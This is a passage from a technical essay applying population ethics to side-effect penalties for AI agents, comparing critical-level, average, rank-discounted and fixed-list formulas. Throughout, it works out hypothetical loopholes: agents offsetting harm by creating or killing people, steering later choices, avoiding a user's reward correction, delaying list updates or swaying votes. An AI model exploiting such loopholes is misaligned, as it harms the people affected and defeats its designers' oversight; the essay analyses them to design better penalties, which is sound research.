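An agent with any of these aggregators may choose differently because of people it can't affect, as an average utilitarian does with Euclid. Plan 1 has a higher mean than Plan 2, 4.67 to 3.71, if no one else exists. If there are also two strangers whose welfare is 1 whatever the agent does, Plan 1 still has the higher mean, 3.2 to 3.11. With three such strangers, Plan 2 has the higher mean, 2.9 to 2.83. An agent that maximizes the mean and counts two strangers when there are three would pick the wrong plan by its own standard.

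Strangers also change the size of the penalty, which the agent weighs against its task reward. Under the average view, taking 4 units from one person among eight billion lowers the mean by half a billionth of a unit, so the penalty weight would have to grow in proportion to the population to deter the agent equally. Under rank-discounting, each stranger who is worse off than everyone in the example multiplies all the penalties by ρ. With ρ = 1/2, ten such strangers shrink Plan 1's penalty from 1 to about a thousandth without changing the ranking of the plans. Asheim and Zuber's axiom for the worst off protects rankings but not the size of penalties.

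### When the world is large

Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas prove in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that, for several families of axiologies, the ranking of options stabilizes once the background population is large enough. The background population is the people who exist in the same numbers at each welfare level whichever option the agent takes. Let Z be a background population with mean welfare c, and let X and Y be two options. If critical-level utilitarianism with level c ranks X above Y, then the average view ranks X and Z together above Y and Z together, provided that Z is large enough.

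The reason is short. Let S(X) be the critical-level score of X, meaning the sum of each person's welfare minus c. The mean of X and Z together exceeds c by S(X)/(|X| + |Z|), where the bars stand for the number of people. When Z is huge, the denominators for X and Y are almost equal, so comparing the means comes to comparing the scores. "Large enough" has an exact meaning for the average view:

|Z| > [|X| × S(Y) − |Y| × S(X)] / [S(X) − S(Y)]

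When the strangers have welfare 1, Plan 2 scores 19 and Plan 1 scores 11. The threshold is 2.5 strangers, so adding the third reversed the ranking of the two plans.

The ratios between differences in value also converge, so the result covers magnitudes too. Suppose a hundred strangers each have a welfare level of 5. Multiplying the fall in the mean by the baseline population gives penalties of 4, 11.66 and 0.98 for the three plans. A critical level of 5 gives 4, 12 and 1. The theorem does not cover options that the critical-level view ranks as equal, and the average view may rank either one higher.

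Tarsney and Thomas prove the same convergence for variable-value views, again with the background population's mean welfare as the critical level. But they give no general threshold for how large the background must be, because f can keep rising almost in proportion to population size up to any size, however large. A view that behaves like the average view in large enough populations may therefore still behave like the total view in a population of eight billion.

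In between, the critical level depends on how quickly f grows with population. Suppose that one per cent more people raises f by ε per cent. In a large population, an agent that changes the numbers only slightly then faces a critical level of about (1 − ε) times the mean. A nearly flat f gives a level near the mean, and a nearly proportional f gives a level near zero. Spears and Stefánsson argue that f must be close to proportional. They assume a future that is vast and far more prosperous than the present, and ask whether adding a happy professor from our time would make it worse. Most readers will say no. If the professor's welfare is 10 and the mean is 100, the level must then be 10 or less, so ε must be at least 0.9. In their own calculations, both number-dampened and rank-discounted views become nearly totalist. The argument depends on the prosperous future, and someone who thinks that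 adding a life far below the average does make the world worse can resist it. Designers who accept it get a critical level close to zero and a penalty that newcomers can offset.

Convergence also turns a concern for equality into weights on people's losses. Suppose designers take total welfare and subtract, for each person, a quarter of the average welfare gap between two people. If half of a large background population has welfare 2 and half has welfare 10, a unit of loss counts 1.5 for someone below 2, 1 for someone between 2 and 10, and 0.5 for someone above 10. The critical level is 1.33.

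| Aggregator | What an agent among billions faces |
|---|---|
| Average | a level equal to the background's mean |
| Number-dampened | a level of about (1 − ε) times the mean |
| Level depends on headcount | the level for the current headcount |
| Restricted critical-level | α, the mean or zero, depending on the mean |
| Total minus a charge for inequality | weights that fall as welfare rises, and the level they imply |
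| Rank-discounted, with weights that never fall below a positive floor | a level of zero |

In each of these cases, choosing a formula means choosing a level, a set of weights or both. So the earlier proof that no single level gives Plan 1 the lowest penalty also applies to the average and number-dampened views. The number-dampened formula no longer succeeds on the three plans once the designers count the neighbours.

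The objections to critical levels also apply to levels that depend on who else exists. A single critical level leads to either the repugnant conclusion or the sadistic conclusion. An average view can lead to either one when the choice is about whom to add, depending on how well off the people the choice doesn't affect are.

### Where the convergence fails

Asheim and Zuber's formula, whose weights shrink towards zero, doesn't converge to any sum of this kind. As the background grows, a better-off person's weight becomes vanishingly small relative to a worse-off person's. With ρ = 0.999999, a person with a billion people below them has a weight of about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which is too small for standard computer arithmetic to store, so an agent could harm that person without any penalty. Tarsney and Thomas show that, for options within the background's range of welfare, the view approaches absolute priority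 for the worst off, with the critical level at the welfare of the best-off person in the background. If enough people have a welfare of 100, an agent would rather add two people at 99 than one at 98 and one at 1,000.

The theorem also doesn't apply when the background is small. Suppose the designers of a household robot tell it to count only the three residents, or the designers of an office system tell it to count only the staff. The choice of formula then determines which plan gets the lowest penalty. Plan 2 does under the sum, Plan 3 under the average, and Plan 1 under the number-dampened formula. The household is closed only because the robot's designers chose to leave out the neighbours, which they wouldn't need to do with a critical-level formula.

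An agent whose effects are as large as the background is another exception. Tarsney and Thomas consider a present generation of 10¹⁰ people and a future population of 10¹⁷ that will exist only if a catastrophe doesn't happen. They calculate how much average welfare the present generation should give up to reduce the risk slightly. With a background of 10²⁰, the average view agrees closely with the critical-level view. With a background of 10¹³, the amount under the average view is about 5,000 times smaller, and with no background it is ten million times smaller.

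### Who is in the background

For an agent that affects a few people, almost any definition of the background gives a large enough population, but the definition determines the level. If the background contains only people alive today, the average view uses their mean welfare as the level. If it contains every creature with welfare that has ever lived, animals dominate the average. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. Weighting them by lifespan and number of cortical neurons still leaves the equivalent of about 10¹³ humans, more than a thousand times the number now alive. Most of these animals died young, so their mean welfare is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative. At that level, Plan 2 has no penalty.

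Designers might avoid this by counting only those whom the agent could still affect, which would exclude the past. Tarsney and Thomas give an example where this backfires. Two agents act one after the other, and each maximizes the average welfare of everyone who lives from its own time onward. The first must create either a person at welfare 0, who will die before the second acts, or a person at −1, who will live later. The second will then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If the first agent creates the person at 0, the second ignores that person and creates the one at 6, for an average of 3 from the first agent's point of view. If the first creates the person at −1, the second prefers the three at 5, for an average of 3.5. So the first agent creates the bad life to steer the second. Both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5 to this outcome.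 A single agent that acts at two times could steer its own later choice in the same way.

Outsiders can also steer such an agent. In another of Tarsney and Thomas's examples, the people of the Milky Way hold the average view and those of the Andromeda galaxy hold the total view. The Andromedans create an enormous number of creatures with welfare near zero and send evidence of it. The critical level in the Milky Way falls to about zero, and its people start acting as the Andromedans want. Tarsney and Thomas don't consider this a strong reason to reject the average view, since almost any agent can be exploited in some way. The problem is more serious for a penalty, because an agent knows about distant populations only through data. Someone who falsified those data could move the critical level, and so change which harms the agent can offset, without creating anyone.

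## Fixing the list of people instead of choosing a level

Nearly every formula so far lets an agent offset harm by adding or removing people, because each one scores whole populations. A penalty can avoid this by scoring only the people who exist when the agent decides. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, quotes Jan Narveson's remark that "morality has to do with how we treat whatever people there are". For Narveson, whether there should be more or fewer people is a matter of taste.

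This position is stronger for a penalty than for a theory of value. A theory of value has to rank futures even when they have no people in common, but a penalty is only one part of an agent's reward. If a town wants more children, its officials can make that part of the agent's task, and the penalty need only keep the agent from hurting residents.

### Hibbard's list

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, works out such a design for a very powerful agent that serves all of humanity. The designers compile a list D of the humans alive when the agent starts to act. The agent has a learned model of each of them. For each possible future, it asks every modelled person how good that future would be for them, on a scale from 0 to 1, and parents or guardians answer for young children. The score of a future is

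u = Σ f(u_d) / |D|

where u_d is person d's rating, |D| is the number of people on the list, and f is an increasing, concave function that gives priority to low ratings. With a fixed list it makes no difference that this is an average and not a sum, and the formula has no critical level because nobody can join.

Hibbard fixes the list so that the agent has no motive to create humans who are easy to satisfy. He also fixes people's values by having the agent consult each person as they are now, because it could otherwise alter people until they gave everything a high rating. Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition, in which an advanced AI does what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, also starts from a fixed group. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* specifies "currently existing humans".

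People who die stay on Hibbard's list with a score of 0. He considered dropping them, but an agent that expected the list to shrink might then cause the deaths of people with low ratings. He also considered scoring a future by its lowest rating, but found no good way to treat deaths under that rule. If the dead score 0, the minimum stays at 0 after the first death, whatever the agent does. Leaving them out would again give the agent an incentive to cause the death of whoever is worst off.

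### Losses only

Hibbard's objective lets one listed person's gain offset another's loss. Designers who want a penalty can keep his list but penalize only losses. The table compares this with a critical level of 3. The last column adds a penalty for creating people whose lives are bad for them.

| What the agent does | Critical level of 3 | Fixed list, losses only | Fixed list plus charge |
|---|---|---|---|
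| Plan 1: harm one | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Plan 2: harm one, add four at 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Plan 3: harm one, remove one at 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Raise all three by 1, add four at 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Add one person at −5 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Add nine people at 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Plan 2 gets the same penalty as Plan 1, no matter how many people the agent adds or how well they live. Plan 3's penalty is 2 higher than Plan 1's, because the person at welfare 2 stays on the list and falls to 0. The agent gains nothing by adding or removing people, and the designer doesn't have to choose a critical level. In the example of the disabled child, an agent that diverts the family's support to a second child gets a penalty of 5, which is the first child's whole loss. With a critical level of 3, the penalty was only 2.

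People whom the agent doesn't affect also add nothing to the penalty, because they have no loss. The agent therefore needn't know how many such people there are or how they live, and nobody can weaken the penalty by sending false data about distant populations.

Hibbard scores the dead at 0 however well they had lived, which amounts to counting only future welfare, not welfare over a whole life. Killing the person at 2 is then a loss of only 2, while lowering the best-off person from 10 to 6 is a loss of 4, so an agent forced to choose would kill. A concave f corrects this. With f(u) = 1 − 2^(−u/4), the killing is a loss of 0.29 and the other harm is a loss of 0.18.

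Death can also carry a smaller penalty than injury. If a task would push the person at 2 down to −3, the penalty is 5, but killing that person first reduces it to 2. This can't happen on Hibbard's scale, because nobody can rate a future below 0. However, the agent would then treat death and a life of agony as equally bad.

### A charge for bad new lives

The plain fixed list gives no penalty for adding one person at −5. Greaves makes the same objection to presentism, the view that only people who exist now matter. She compares two possible futures, one in which everybody has a blissful life and one in which everybody has a hellish life. Nobody in either future is alive yet, so presentism ranks them as equally good. An agent with a fixed list would also give both futures a penalty of zero, and it would choose the hellish one if that made its task slightly easier.

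The usual repair is to penalize the agent for bad new lives and give it no credit for good ones. Thornley describes the reasoning in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*, though he argues against theories built on it: a person with a bad life can complain about having been created, but someone who would have been happy and was never created can't complain. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, notes that many people find this asymmetry compelling. In a penalty, it means treating non-existence as welfare 0 for anyone whose life would be bad, so a newcomer at −5 adds 5 to the penalty.

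Penalizing newcomers brings back a critical level, because designers must decide where the penalty starts. If it starts at t, a newcomer at v adds max(t − v, 0). With t = 3, the agent again creates the person at −5 to avoid creating the nine at 2. With t = −2, creating someone at −1 adds no penalty. Only t = 0 penalizes every bad life and no good one, so the level is far easier to choose here than for a ranking. Newcomers never earn credit, so they still can't offset harm to anyone else. But, as with the plain sum, the zero has to be in the right place on every newcomer's scale.

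Penalizing bad lives without letting good lives offset the penalty also discourages births. Suppose an agent at a fertility clinic could help bring about 1,000 births, and five of the children would have lives at −4. The penalty is 20, and the 995 good lives don't reduce it. If the only way to avoid the births were to take 4 units from each of four existing people, the agent would do so, because the penalty for that is 16.

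A defender can borrow Pummer's distinction between requiring and permitting reasons, which *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* (Campbell and Kaczmarek, 2026) discusses. A requiring reason can make an act obligatory, while a permitting reason can only stop an act from being wrong. If good new lives provide permitting reasons, they can cancel the penalty for bad new lives but can't offset harm to people on the list. The clinic's penalty then falls to zero, but so does the penalty for creating one person with welfare −5 along with five others with welfare 1.

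The penalty is zero for newcomers whose lives are good, even if those lives could easily have been much better. Campbell and Kaczmarek imagine someone who can create a person with a fantastic life, create the same person with a life barely worth living, or create nobody. They think the second option is wrong. All three options have zero penalty here, so the agent would choose the second if it took the least work.

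Measuring each newcomer's loss from the best life they could have had is worse, as a case that Campbell and Kaczmarek take from Jacob Ross shows:

| | Anne | Bob | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | doesn't exist | 9 |
| Option 2 | 10 | 10 | 990 |
| Option 3 | −2000 | 1000 | 2010 |

Option 1 has the least harm, although Option 2 is better for Anne and gives Bob a good life. Bob's 990 units of harm come entirely from comparing Option 2 with an option that would be catastrophic for Anne. If Option 1 is the baseline, a penalty that counts only losses to a fixed list of people avoids this mistake and is zero for Option 2.

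Defenders can answer that people who will exist anyway should come first. Campbell and Kaczmarek reject giving them absolute priority, using an example in which Josie exists whatever happens. Either she has welfare 101 and n new people live at 1, or she has 99 and the same n people also live at 99. Under the fixed list, the first option is better even if n is a million. Designers could put the newcomers' welfare into the task reward, as the town's officials might. But side-effect penalties exist because designers forget things, and a penalty that ignores newcomers doesn't protect them when the designers forget them too.

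### People born after the list

A list that never changes soon leaves out most of the people it should protect. Hibbard would therefore redefine the agent's objective periodically, "without regard to its optimality according to the current utility function". The redefinition is part of the agent's design, not an action it chooses. He suggests that the people currently on the list decide by consensus who counts as human, so that beings created by new means can be added. He also wants the agent to relearn people's values, since people today would not want to live by the prejudices of past centuries. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), alignment methods still fail to account for changes in society.

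A newborn has no protection until the list is redrawn. Redrawing it often shortens this gap but doesn't help against delayed harm. An agent might bury a drum of solvent because that is the cheapest way to get rid of it. Eight years later the drum leaks and lowers the welfare of ten children by 4 units each. None of them was alive when the drum was buried, so the penalty that day was zero. All ten are on the list by the time of the leak, but if the baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, it already includes the buried drum, and the 40 units of harm are never penalized.

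One reply is to list everyone who will exist regardless of what the agent does, including people not yet born. Greaves calls the corresponding view necessitarianism and points out that a person's standing then depends on which options are available. Suppose a child will have welfare 8 under one plan and 3 under another. If those are the only plans and the better one is the baseline, the second plan gets a penalty of 5. If the agent also has a third plan under which the child is never born, the child drops off the list and the second plan gets no penalty. The list would also be short. Pummer observes that a carbon policy changes when and how people conceive children, and so who will exist, and many smaller interventions probably do the same.

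Another reply is to compare newcomers with the different people who would have been born in their place. Campbell and Kaczmarek call the difference in welfare non-identity shortfall. If an agent can create either Bob at welfare 1 or Carl at welfare 10, creating Bob has a shortfall of 9. A penalty on this shortfall would apply to burying the solvent drum even if the burial changed which ten children were born. But the comparison works only when the same number of people are born either way. If one plan leads to ten births and another to twelve, designers need a rule for the extra two, and any such rule implies a critical level or range.

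The third reply is to keep comparing with inaction from the start of the task and let the agent foresee that the children will join the list. The agent then expects a penalty of 40 for burying the drum, provided the same children would have been born anyway. But an agent that foresees the next list has a reason to influence who is on it.

### Influence over the next list

Under a loss-only penalty, each person added to the list can increase the agent's future penalties but never reduce them. Suppose an agent's routine work reduces each listed resident's welfare by 0.1 units a year. A hundred births would add 10 units a year to the penalty from the next redrawing of the list onward, but the agent would incur no penalty for preventing them, because the unborn aren't on the list. The agent would also have an incentive to finish any harmful work before the redrawing, or to delay the redrawing.

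A small grid world in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has the same structure. An agent is supposed to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function favours rocks, and the user corrects this mistake if the agent passes by. An agent that judges everything by its current reward function and foresees the correction will avoid the user and collect rocks. An agent that plans as if its current reward function would never change has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

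Designers could likewise make the agent plan as if today's list were permanent. I think this is the best reply to the worry about influence, but such an agent buries the drum. This approach also depends on the list having no direct effect on the world. If residents cooperate more readily with an agent that has to protect them, the agent has an incentive to get them on the list.

Hibbard worried about a version of this problem, in which an agent whose plans assume fixed human values, while its design keeps updating them, might modify its own design to stop the updates. In his later design, the agent learns to predict its own scoring, including the updates, and a filter removes the incentive to manipulate people. If the people who exist after an action rate the same events more highly than the people who existed before it, the action can score 0. The filter catches an agent that creates people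 who are easy to please, but not one that keeps people off the list, because the raters then stay the same.

If adding someone to the list requires consensus among current members, a list that starts out without some group of people could keep excluding them. The agent would also have a reason to encourage members to vote against newcomers. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem, in which an AI system can turn its user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. If designers record his preferences after he has become one, the system will keep him that way. Asking him again later may not help, since he will ask for more of the same. Designers can remove much of the risk of exclusion by admitting every newborn automatically and keeping the vote for unusual cases.

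To prevent the agent from influencing the list at all, designers could use the list of people who would have existed if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. The 2019 paper proposes this approach for reward functions. Carroll and colleagues examined a similar rule for preferences and found that it could still lead to undesirable influence. The same was true of most of the eight objectives they compared, and the rest were too cautious to be practical.

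When the rule uses a list of people, a child whose birth the agent prevents is still on the list, so preventing a life at 3 incurs a penalty of 3, as it would with a critical level of zero. A child who exists only because of the agent is never on the list, so the fertility clinic's agent could harm the children it helped bring into the world, at any age, without a penalty.

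## Does the population mean everyone who ever lives or everyone present now?

Hibbard keeps people on his list after they die, whereas the critical-level scores for Plan 3 left the removed person out of the sum. How a death should be treated depends on what "population" means. In population ethics it means everyone who ever lives. Blackorby and colleagues rank complete histories of the universe and give each person a single number for their whole life, so killing someone shortens a life but does not change the population's size. A side-effect penalty is usually computed from a state, which no longer includes anyone who has died.

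The same formula can rank an act in opposite ways on the two readings. Suppose three people have each had 4 units of welfare so far and have 10, 6 and 2 still to come. If an agent painlessly kills the third person, the average still to come rises from 6 to 8, because only the survivors are counted. The killing is therefore an improvement on the average view applied to the present moment. Over whole lives, the killing lowers the average from 10 (14, 10 and 6) to 9.33 (14, 10 and 4).

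*Be Considerate* leaves the choice open. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues write that their set of value functions does not require committing to how many agents exist. If designers keep a dead person's value function in the set, its value is zero because the dead collect no further reward. Zero is a sensible score for a death only if living on would have had a positive value. In Craft-World, where every step subtracts a point, death would raise an agent's return from negative to zero, so the losses-only form would count the death as no harm.

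### Valuing one moment at a time

In *The value of living longer*, Broome uses the name "snapshot approach" for valuing everyone's welfare at each moment separately and then combining the moments. To make his main objection, he compares two countries. In both, exactly two people are alive at any time, all with the same constant welfare, but people in one country live twice as long. At every moment the two countries look identical, so the snapshot approach ranks them as equally good, although most people would prefer the longer lives.

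Suppose an agent runs a care home with two beds, and its penalty depends on the total welfare of whoever occupies them each night. If one resident dies and somebody equally content moves in the next morning, the penalty is zero. The agent could therefore let residents die early without penalty, as long as it promptly filled their beds with equally content people.

Heitzig and Potham also work moment by moment. They combine everyone's power in a state into P and then combine the values of P over time. Their measure does take some account of longevity, because someone who will die soon has less chance of attaining distant goals and so has less power now. Broome considers this kind of repair, in which a person's life expectancy counts as part of their welfare at each moment, and argues that it fails because longer-lived people are counted at more moments. In one country, everyone lives two years.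 In another, three-quarters of the people live one year and a quarter live three, arranged so that one person of each kind is always alive. The life expectancies of the two people alive add up to four years at every moment in both countries, so the countries still tie at every moment. Yet twelve years of life are shared among six people in the first country and eight in the second. Broome admits that somebody might invent a better repair.

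A positive critical level makes the snapshot approach worse. If the snapshot formula subtracts k from each person's welfare in every period, someone who lives T periods with lifetime welfare u adds u − kT to the total. Under the lifetime formula, the same person adds u − c. The two formulas agree for every length of life only if k and c are both zero. In *Intertemporally Consistent Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997) prove more generally, allowing for discounting, that period-by-period evaluations can agree with a single ranking of whole histories only if the principles lead to the repugnant conclusion.

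If a critical level of k = 3 is subtracted every period, someone who has welfare 2 in each of ten periods has a lifetime welfare of 20 but adds −10 to the total. An agent would gain one unit for every period it cut from that person's life. Designers who want a positive critical level therefore have to subtract it once per life.

### Ignoring the dead without ignoring the past

An agent that ranks whole histories seems to need to know about everyone who has ever lived. Blackorby and colleagues' 1995 paper on intertemporal population ethics limits how much of the past can matter with an axiom called independence of the utilities of the dead. The paper lets population size, lifetime welfare, length of life and date of birth all vary between outcomes. *Intertemporal Social Evaluation* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2005) states a version of the axiom for a fixed population. It applies to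 two outcomes if everyone whose life ends before some period t has the same lifetime welfare, birth date and length of life in both, and everyone else is born in t or later. The ranking of the two outcomes must then not depend on how well the dead lived.

Suppose Ada lives and dies in the first of two periods, and Dora and Eli are born in the second. An agent can give Dora and Eli a welfare of 5 each, or give Dora 12 and Eli 2. Rank-discounting with ρ = 1/2 favours the unequal option by 1 to 0.75 if Ada's lifetime welfare was −3, but the equal option by 6.75 to 6.5 if it was 3, so it violates the axiom. Under a plain sum, Ada's welfare adds the same amount to both options and can't affect the choice.

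The axiom doesn't permit the agent to ignore the past of people who may still be alive. Suppose Ben and Cleo both live in the first period, with welfare 8 and 2 so far, and a hospital has one dose of a drug that would give either of them 3 more units in the second. With the concave function g(u) = 1 − 2^(−u/4), the dose adds 0.10 if Ben gets it and 0.29 if Cleo does. Someone who looked only at the second period would have no reason to prefer either, since each would gain 3 units. Blackorby and colleagues describe this requirement by saying that history must matter to some extent.

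On its own the axiom is weak. If generations always overlap, there is never a moment at which everyone is either dead or unborn, and the axiom rules out nothing. It becomes powerful when combined with a version of strong Pareto for whole histories, which makes two outcomes equally good if everyone has the same lifetime welfare in both, whenever they live. The argument takes three steps:

- Take two outcomes and a group of people who have the same lifetime welfare in both. Move the group's lives to the earliest periods and everybody else's to a later time, when the whole group is dead. By Pareto, neither outcome becomes better or worse.
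- The group now consists of dead people whose lives are the same in both outcomes, so by the axiom their welfare can't affect the ranking.
- Move everyone back. The ranking doesn't depend on the welfare of anyone whom the choice leaves unaffected, dead or alive.

For a fixed population, this leads to a sum of terms g(uᵢ), by the same Debreu theorem that underlies the critical-level formula. The 1995 paper also lets the number of people vary and arrives at the critical-level family. It is easiest to see why there is a single constant level if the agent must disregard both how many dead people there are and how well they lived. The same rearrangement then yields existence independence, which requires the level to be the same for every population.

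An obvious objection is that nobody can move a person's life to another century. Blackorby and his co-authors answer that their results only need birth dates to shift by some months, which is possible because the length of pregnancy varies. They also offer a version that never moves anyone and applies Pareto to lists of welfare levels, regardless of whose they are.

Under the axiom, an agent can discard its records of people who have died. If g is concave, it needs to know the past welfare of every living person its choice affects. If the formula is a plain sum, it needs only their expected future welfare, because their past welfare adds the same amount to the sum whatever the agent does.

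### The penalty for a death

Let p be the welfare a person has had so far and f the welfare still to come if the agent does nothing. The person's lifetime welfare is v = p + f. Under critical-level utilitarianism without g, this person adds p + f − c to the sum, where c is the critical level. If the agent kills them now, they add p − c, so the loss is f and the critical level cancels out. If the agent's formula instead drops the dead and scores only future welfare, the loss is f − c, so killing anyone whose remaining welfare is below c counts as a gain.

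The table applies both treatments to Plan 3, supposing that the removed person's welfare of 2 is all still to come.

| c | Plan 1: harm one | Plan 2: harm one, add four at 3 | Plan 3, if the dead drop off the list | Plan 3, if the dead stay on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 |

If the population includes the dead, any critical level above 3 gives Plan 1 the lowest penalty. The proof that no single level can do this assumed that the agent gets credit of c for removing a person, but killing someone no longer earns that credit. The level now affects only births, which fits Broome's distinction between extending lives and adding new ones.

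Counting everyone who ever lives also weakens the case for a critical level of zero. That level was much safer for an agent that could kill, but only because the score left out the dead. The other objections to a high level remain, including the sadistic conclusion and the penalty for welcome births. The agent also still gets credit for preventing births. If a child would otherwise have been born and had a lifetime welfare of 2, an agent with c = 4 gains 2 units by preventing the child's conception.

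One incentive to kill remains because f can be negative. Suppose a hospital agent expects a patient's remaining life to be worth −4. Letting the patient die reduces a net penalty by 4, which cancels all the harm in Plan 1. The agent makes this estimate itself, and the lower the estimate, the more credit it gets. A loss-only penalty gives no credit for the death, but the agent can still use death to avoid a penalty for a worse injury.

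Heitzig and Potham's first condition on the set of possible goals is that every state must satisfy at least one of them, so a person's power under their measure is never below 0 bits, the score of someone who has died. Killing someone therefore can't raise their score, but it also doesn't lower the score of someone locked in a cell with no choices left, who already scores 0 bits.

### People who leave the agent's model

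People can disappear from a state without dying. Residents move out of the care home, staff change jobs, and a camera loses sight of people who are perfectly well. When a person isn't alive at some time, Broome enters a special symbol in place of their welfare, because zero would be an ordinary level of welfare and the person has none. A program that stores only numbers has to either enter zero or delete the row, and both are wrong for someone who has merely moved away.

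Suppose a resident has 6 units of welfare still to come, and she will enjoy all of them whether or not she leaves. If the model sets her remaining welfare to zero when she leaves, the agent receives a penalty of 6, the same as for killing her, and so has a reason to stop her from leaving. If the model instead removes her from the population and the critical level c is 3, the penalty is 3. For a resident with 2 units to come, removal earns a credit of 1, so the agent gains by evicting that resident.

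People whose lives are interrupted and later resume pose a further problem. In *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, Thornley asks whether an interrupted life is one life or two. His example has two episodes, with welfare 5 and 4. If the critical level is 4, their total value is 9 − 4 = 5 if they belong to one life and 1 + 0 = 1 if they belong to two. If there is instead a critical range from 0 to 4, the values at the upper end are still 5 and 1, but at the lower end the value is 9 either way.

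Thornley's cases involve a machine that gradually turns one person into another, and people who blink out of existence for an instant. If each blink ends one life and begins another, enough blinks make a population of wonderful lives worse than a population of awful ones. As an objection to a theory of value, this depends on a contested view of what makes a life the same life over time. For a software agent, ordinary tracking failures can cause the same problem. Suppose a resident has 20 units to come, but tracking fails nine times, so the model records her as ten short lives of 2 units each. With c = 3, she lowers the sum by 10 instead of raising it by 17. Adding a person at −5 with one unbroken record would lower the sum by only 8.

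The remedy is to record separately whether each person is alive and in view, alive elsewhere, or dead, because a missing row doesn't distinguish these cases. People who leave stay on the list at the welfare the agent predicts for them in their new surroundings. If the list kept their last recorded welfare instead, an agent that evicted a resident onto the street would receive no penalty.

### Replacing one person by another

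Anonymity, which disregards who has which welfare level, also lets one person disappear and be replaced by another. If Ann lives at welfare level 10 in one outcome, and in the other she never exists and Bea lives at 10 instead, the lists of welfare levels are identical, so every anonymous ordering ranks the outcomes as equally good. The critical level or range makes no difference because the number of people is the same. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate, which treats everyone alike, has this property too.

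Treating people as interchangeable is often welcome when they have not yet been conceived. Blackorby and colleagues say this solves the non-identity problem, since a policy that leads to the birth of different, worse-off children is worse even if no particular child can complain. But it is alarming when applied to people already alive, because on the snapshot reading an agent can kill Ann, create Bea with the same future welfare Ann would have had, and receive no penalty.

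The lifetime reading changes the result, because Ann stays on the list. If Ann had f units to come and Bea will have f units over her whole life, the penalty is f for Ann's death and c − f for Bea's birth. The total is c, the critical level, however good the life that the agent cut short. If c = 0, there is no penalty. If c = 3, killing a person at 10 and creating another at 10 has a penalty of 3, less than the 4 for lowering the first person's welfare to 6. If the critical level is a range from 0 to 4, the penalty is 0 under the permissive rule and 4 under the cautious one. Raising the level far enough to deter such killings would also put a large penalty on every ordinary birth, since the penalty for creating a child at 3 is c − 3.

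Designers could add a penalty for death itself. The 2005 framework allows this without giving up anonymity, since it includes rankings in which the value of a life depends on its length or birth date as well as its welfare. Blackorby and colleagues reject these rankings. If one length of life counts as better than another at the same welfare, then by continuity it still counts as better when the person is slightly worse off, so the ranking favors a change that harms somebody and benefits nobody. For instance, a penalty of 5 for every premature death would lead an agent to prolong a dying patient's life through a final year worth −4 to the patient. A penalty for losses to a fixed list of people avoids both problems, since nothing that happens to Bea can reduce the penalty of f for Ann's death.

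### Adding and then removing under a resetting baseline

*Be Considerate* compares the final state with the starting state, so the agent's intermediate actions matter only through their effect on the final state. The stepwise baseline of Krakovna and colleagues resets at every action. Suppose an agent adds a person at welfare 3 in one step, removes them in the next, and lowers another person's welfare by 1 in each step. At the end, the population is the same size as before and one person has lost 2 units of welfare.

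| Formula | Step 1, adding | Step 2, if the newcomer drops off the list | Total | Step 2, if the newcomer dies and stays on the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single level of 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Permissive rule, range 2 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Cautious rule, range 2 to 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

With a single critical level, the removal cancels any credit given for the addition, so the total penalty for the two steps is at least the 2 units that somebody lost. A floor of zero on the penalty at each step can only raise the total.

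Under the permissive rule, the credit is v − L at the addition and U − v at the removal, where L and U are the ends of the range. Each round trip therefore offsets the penalty for U − L units of harm, and the agent can repeat it. With the range from 2 to 4, four round trips take the first person in the example from 10 to 2 without any penalty, while the population returns to its original size. Measured directly against the starting state, the same outcome has a penalty of 8 at every level in the range. The loophole arises because the rule uses the bottom of the range for the addition and the top for the removal, so the penalties summed over the steps can be smaller than the penalty for the whole change at any single level.

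The cautious rule has the opposite fault. It adds U − L to the penalty each time someone enters and leaves the population, even if nobody loses anything. If a hotel agent's model lists only the people in the building, every guest's stay adds this amount. With a range from 1 to 4, two stays add 6, which is more than the penalty for taking 4 units from a member of staff. The penalty also depends on timing, since it is zero if one guest leaves and an equally well-off guest arrives in the same step.

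Counting the dead as part of the population closes the loophole for people who have been born. Killing the newcomer doesn't change the number of people who ever live, so the level drops out of the second step and the agent receives the full penalty of 3 for the death, plus 1 for the harm. The penalties for the two steps then add up to the penalty for the whole sequence under each of the three formulas. The loophole is still open for the unborn. An agent at a fertility clinic can book a treatment that will lead to a birth and cancel it before conception, so a forecast of everyone who will ever live gains a person and then loses one. Under the permissive rule, the agent can hide any amount of harm this way.

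Stepwise penalties add up correctly only if each baseline is what would happen if the agent stopped acting from that point on. Broome's example of two epidemics shows how a different baseline can undercount deaths. Each epidemic kills a tenth of the population, so of a million people, 100,000 die in the first and 90,000 in the second. Without the first, the second would have killed 100,000, so the first adds only 90,000 deaths to the total. The second also adds 90,000, and the sum is 180,000, which is 10,000 fewer than the number who died. An agent that caused both epidemics would avoid the penalty for 10,000 deaths if each baseline left out one epidemic and kept the other. If each baseline is inaction from that point on, the penalties are for 100,000 and 90,000 deaths, which add up to the full 190,000.

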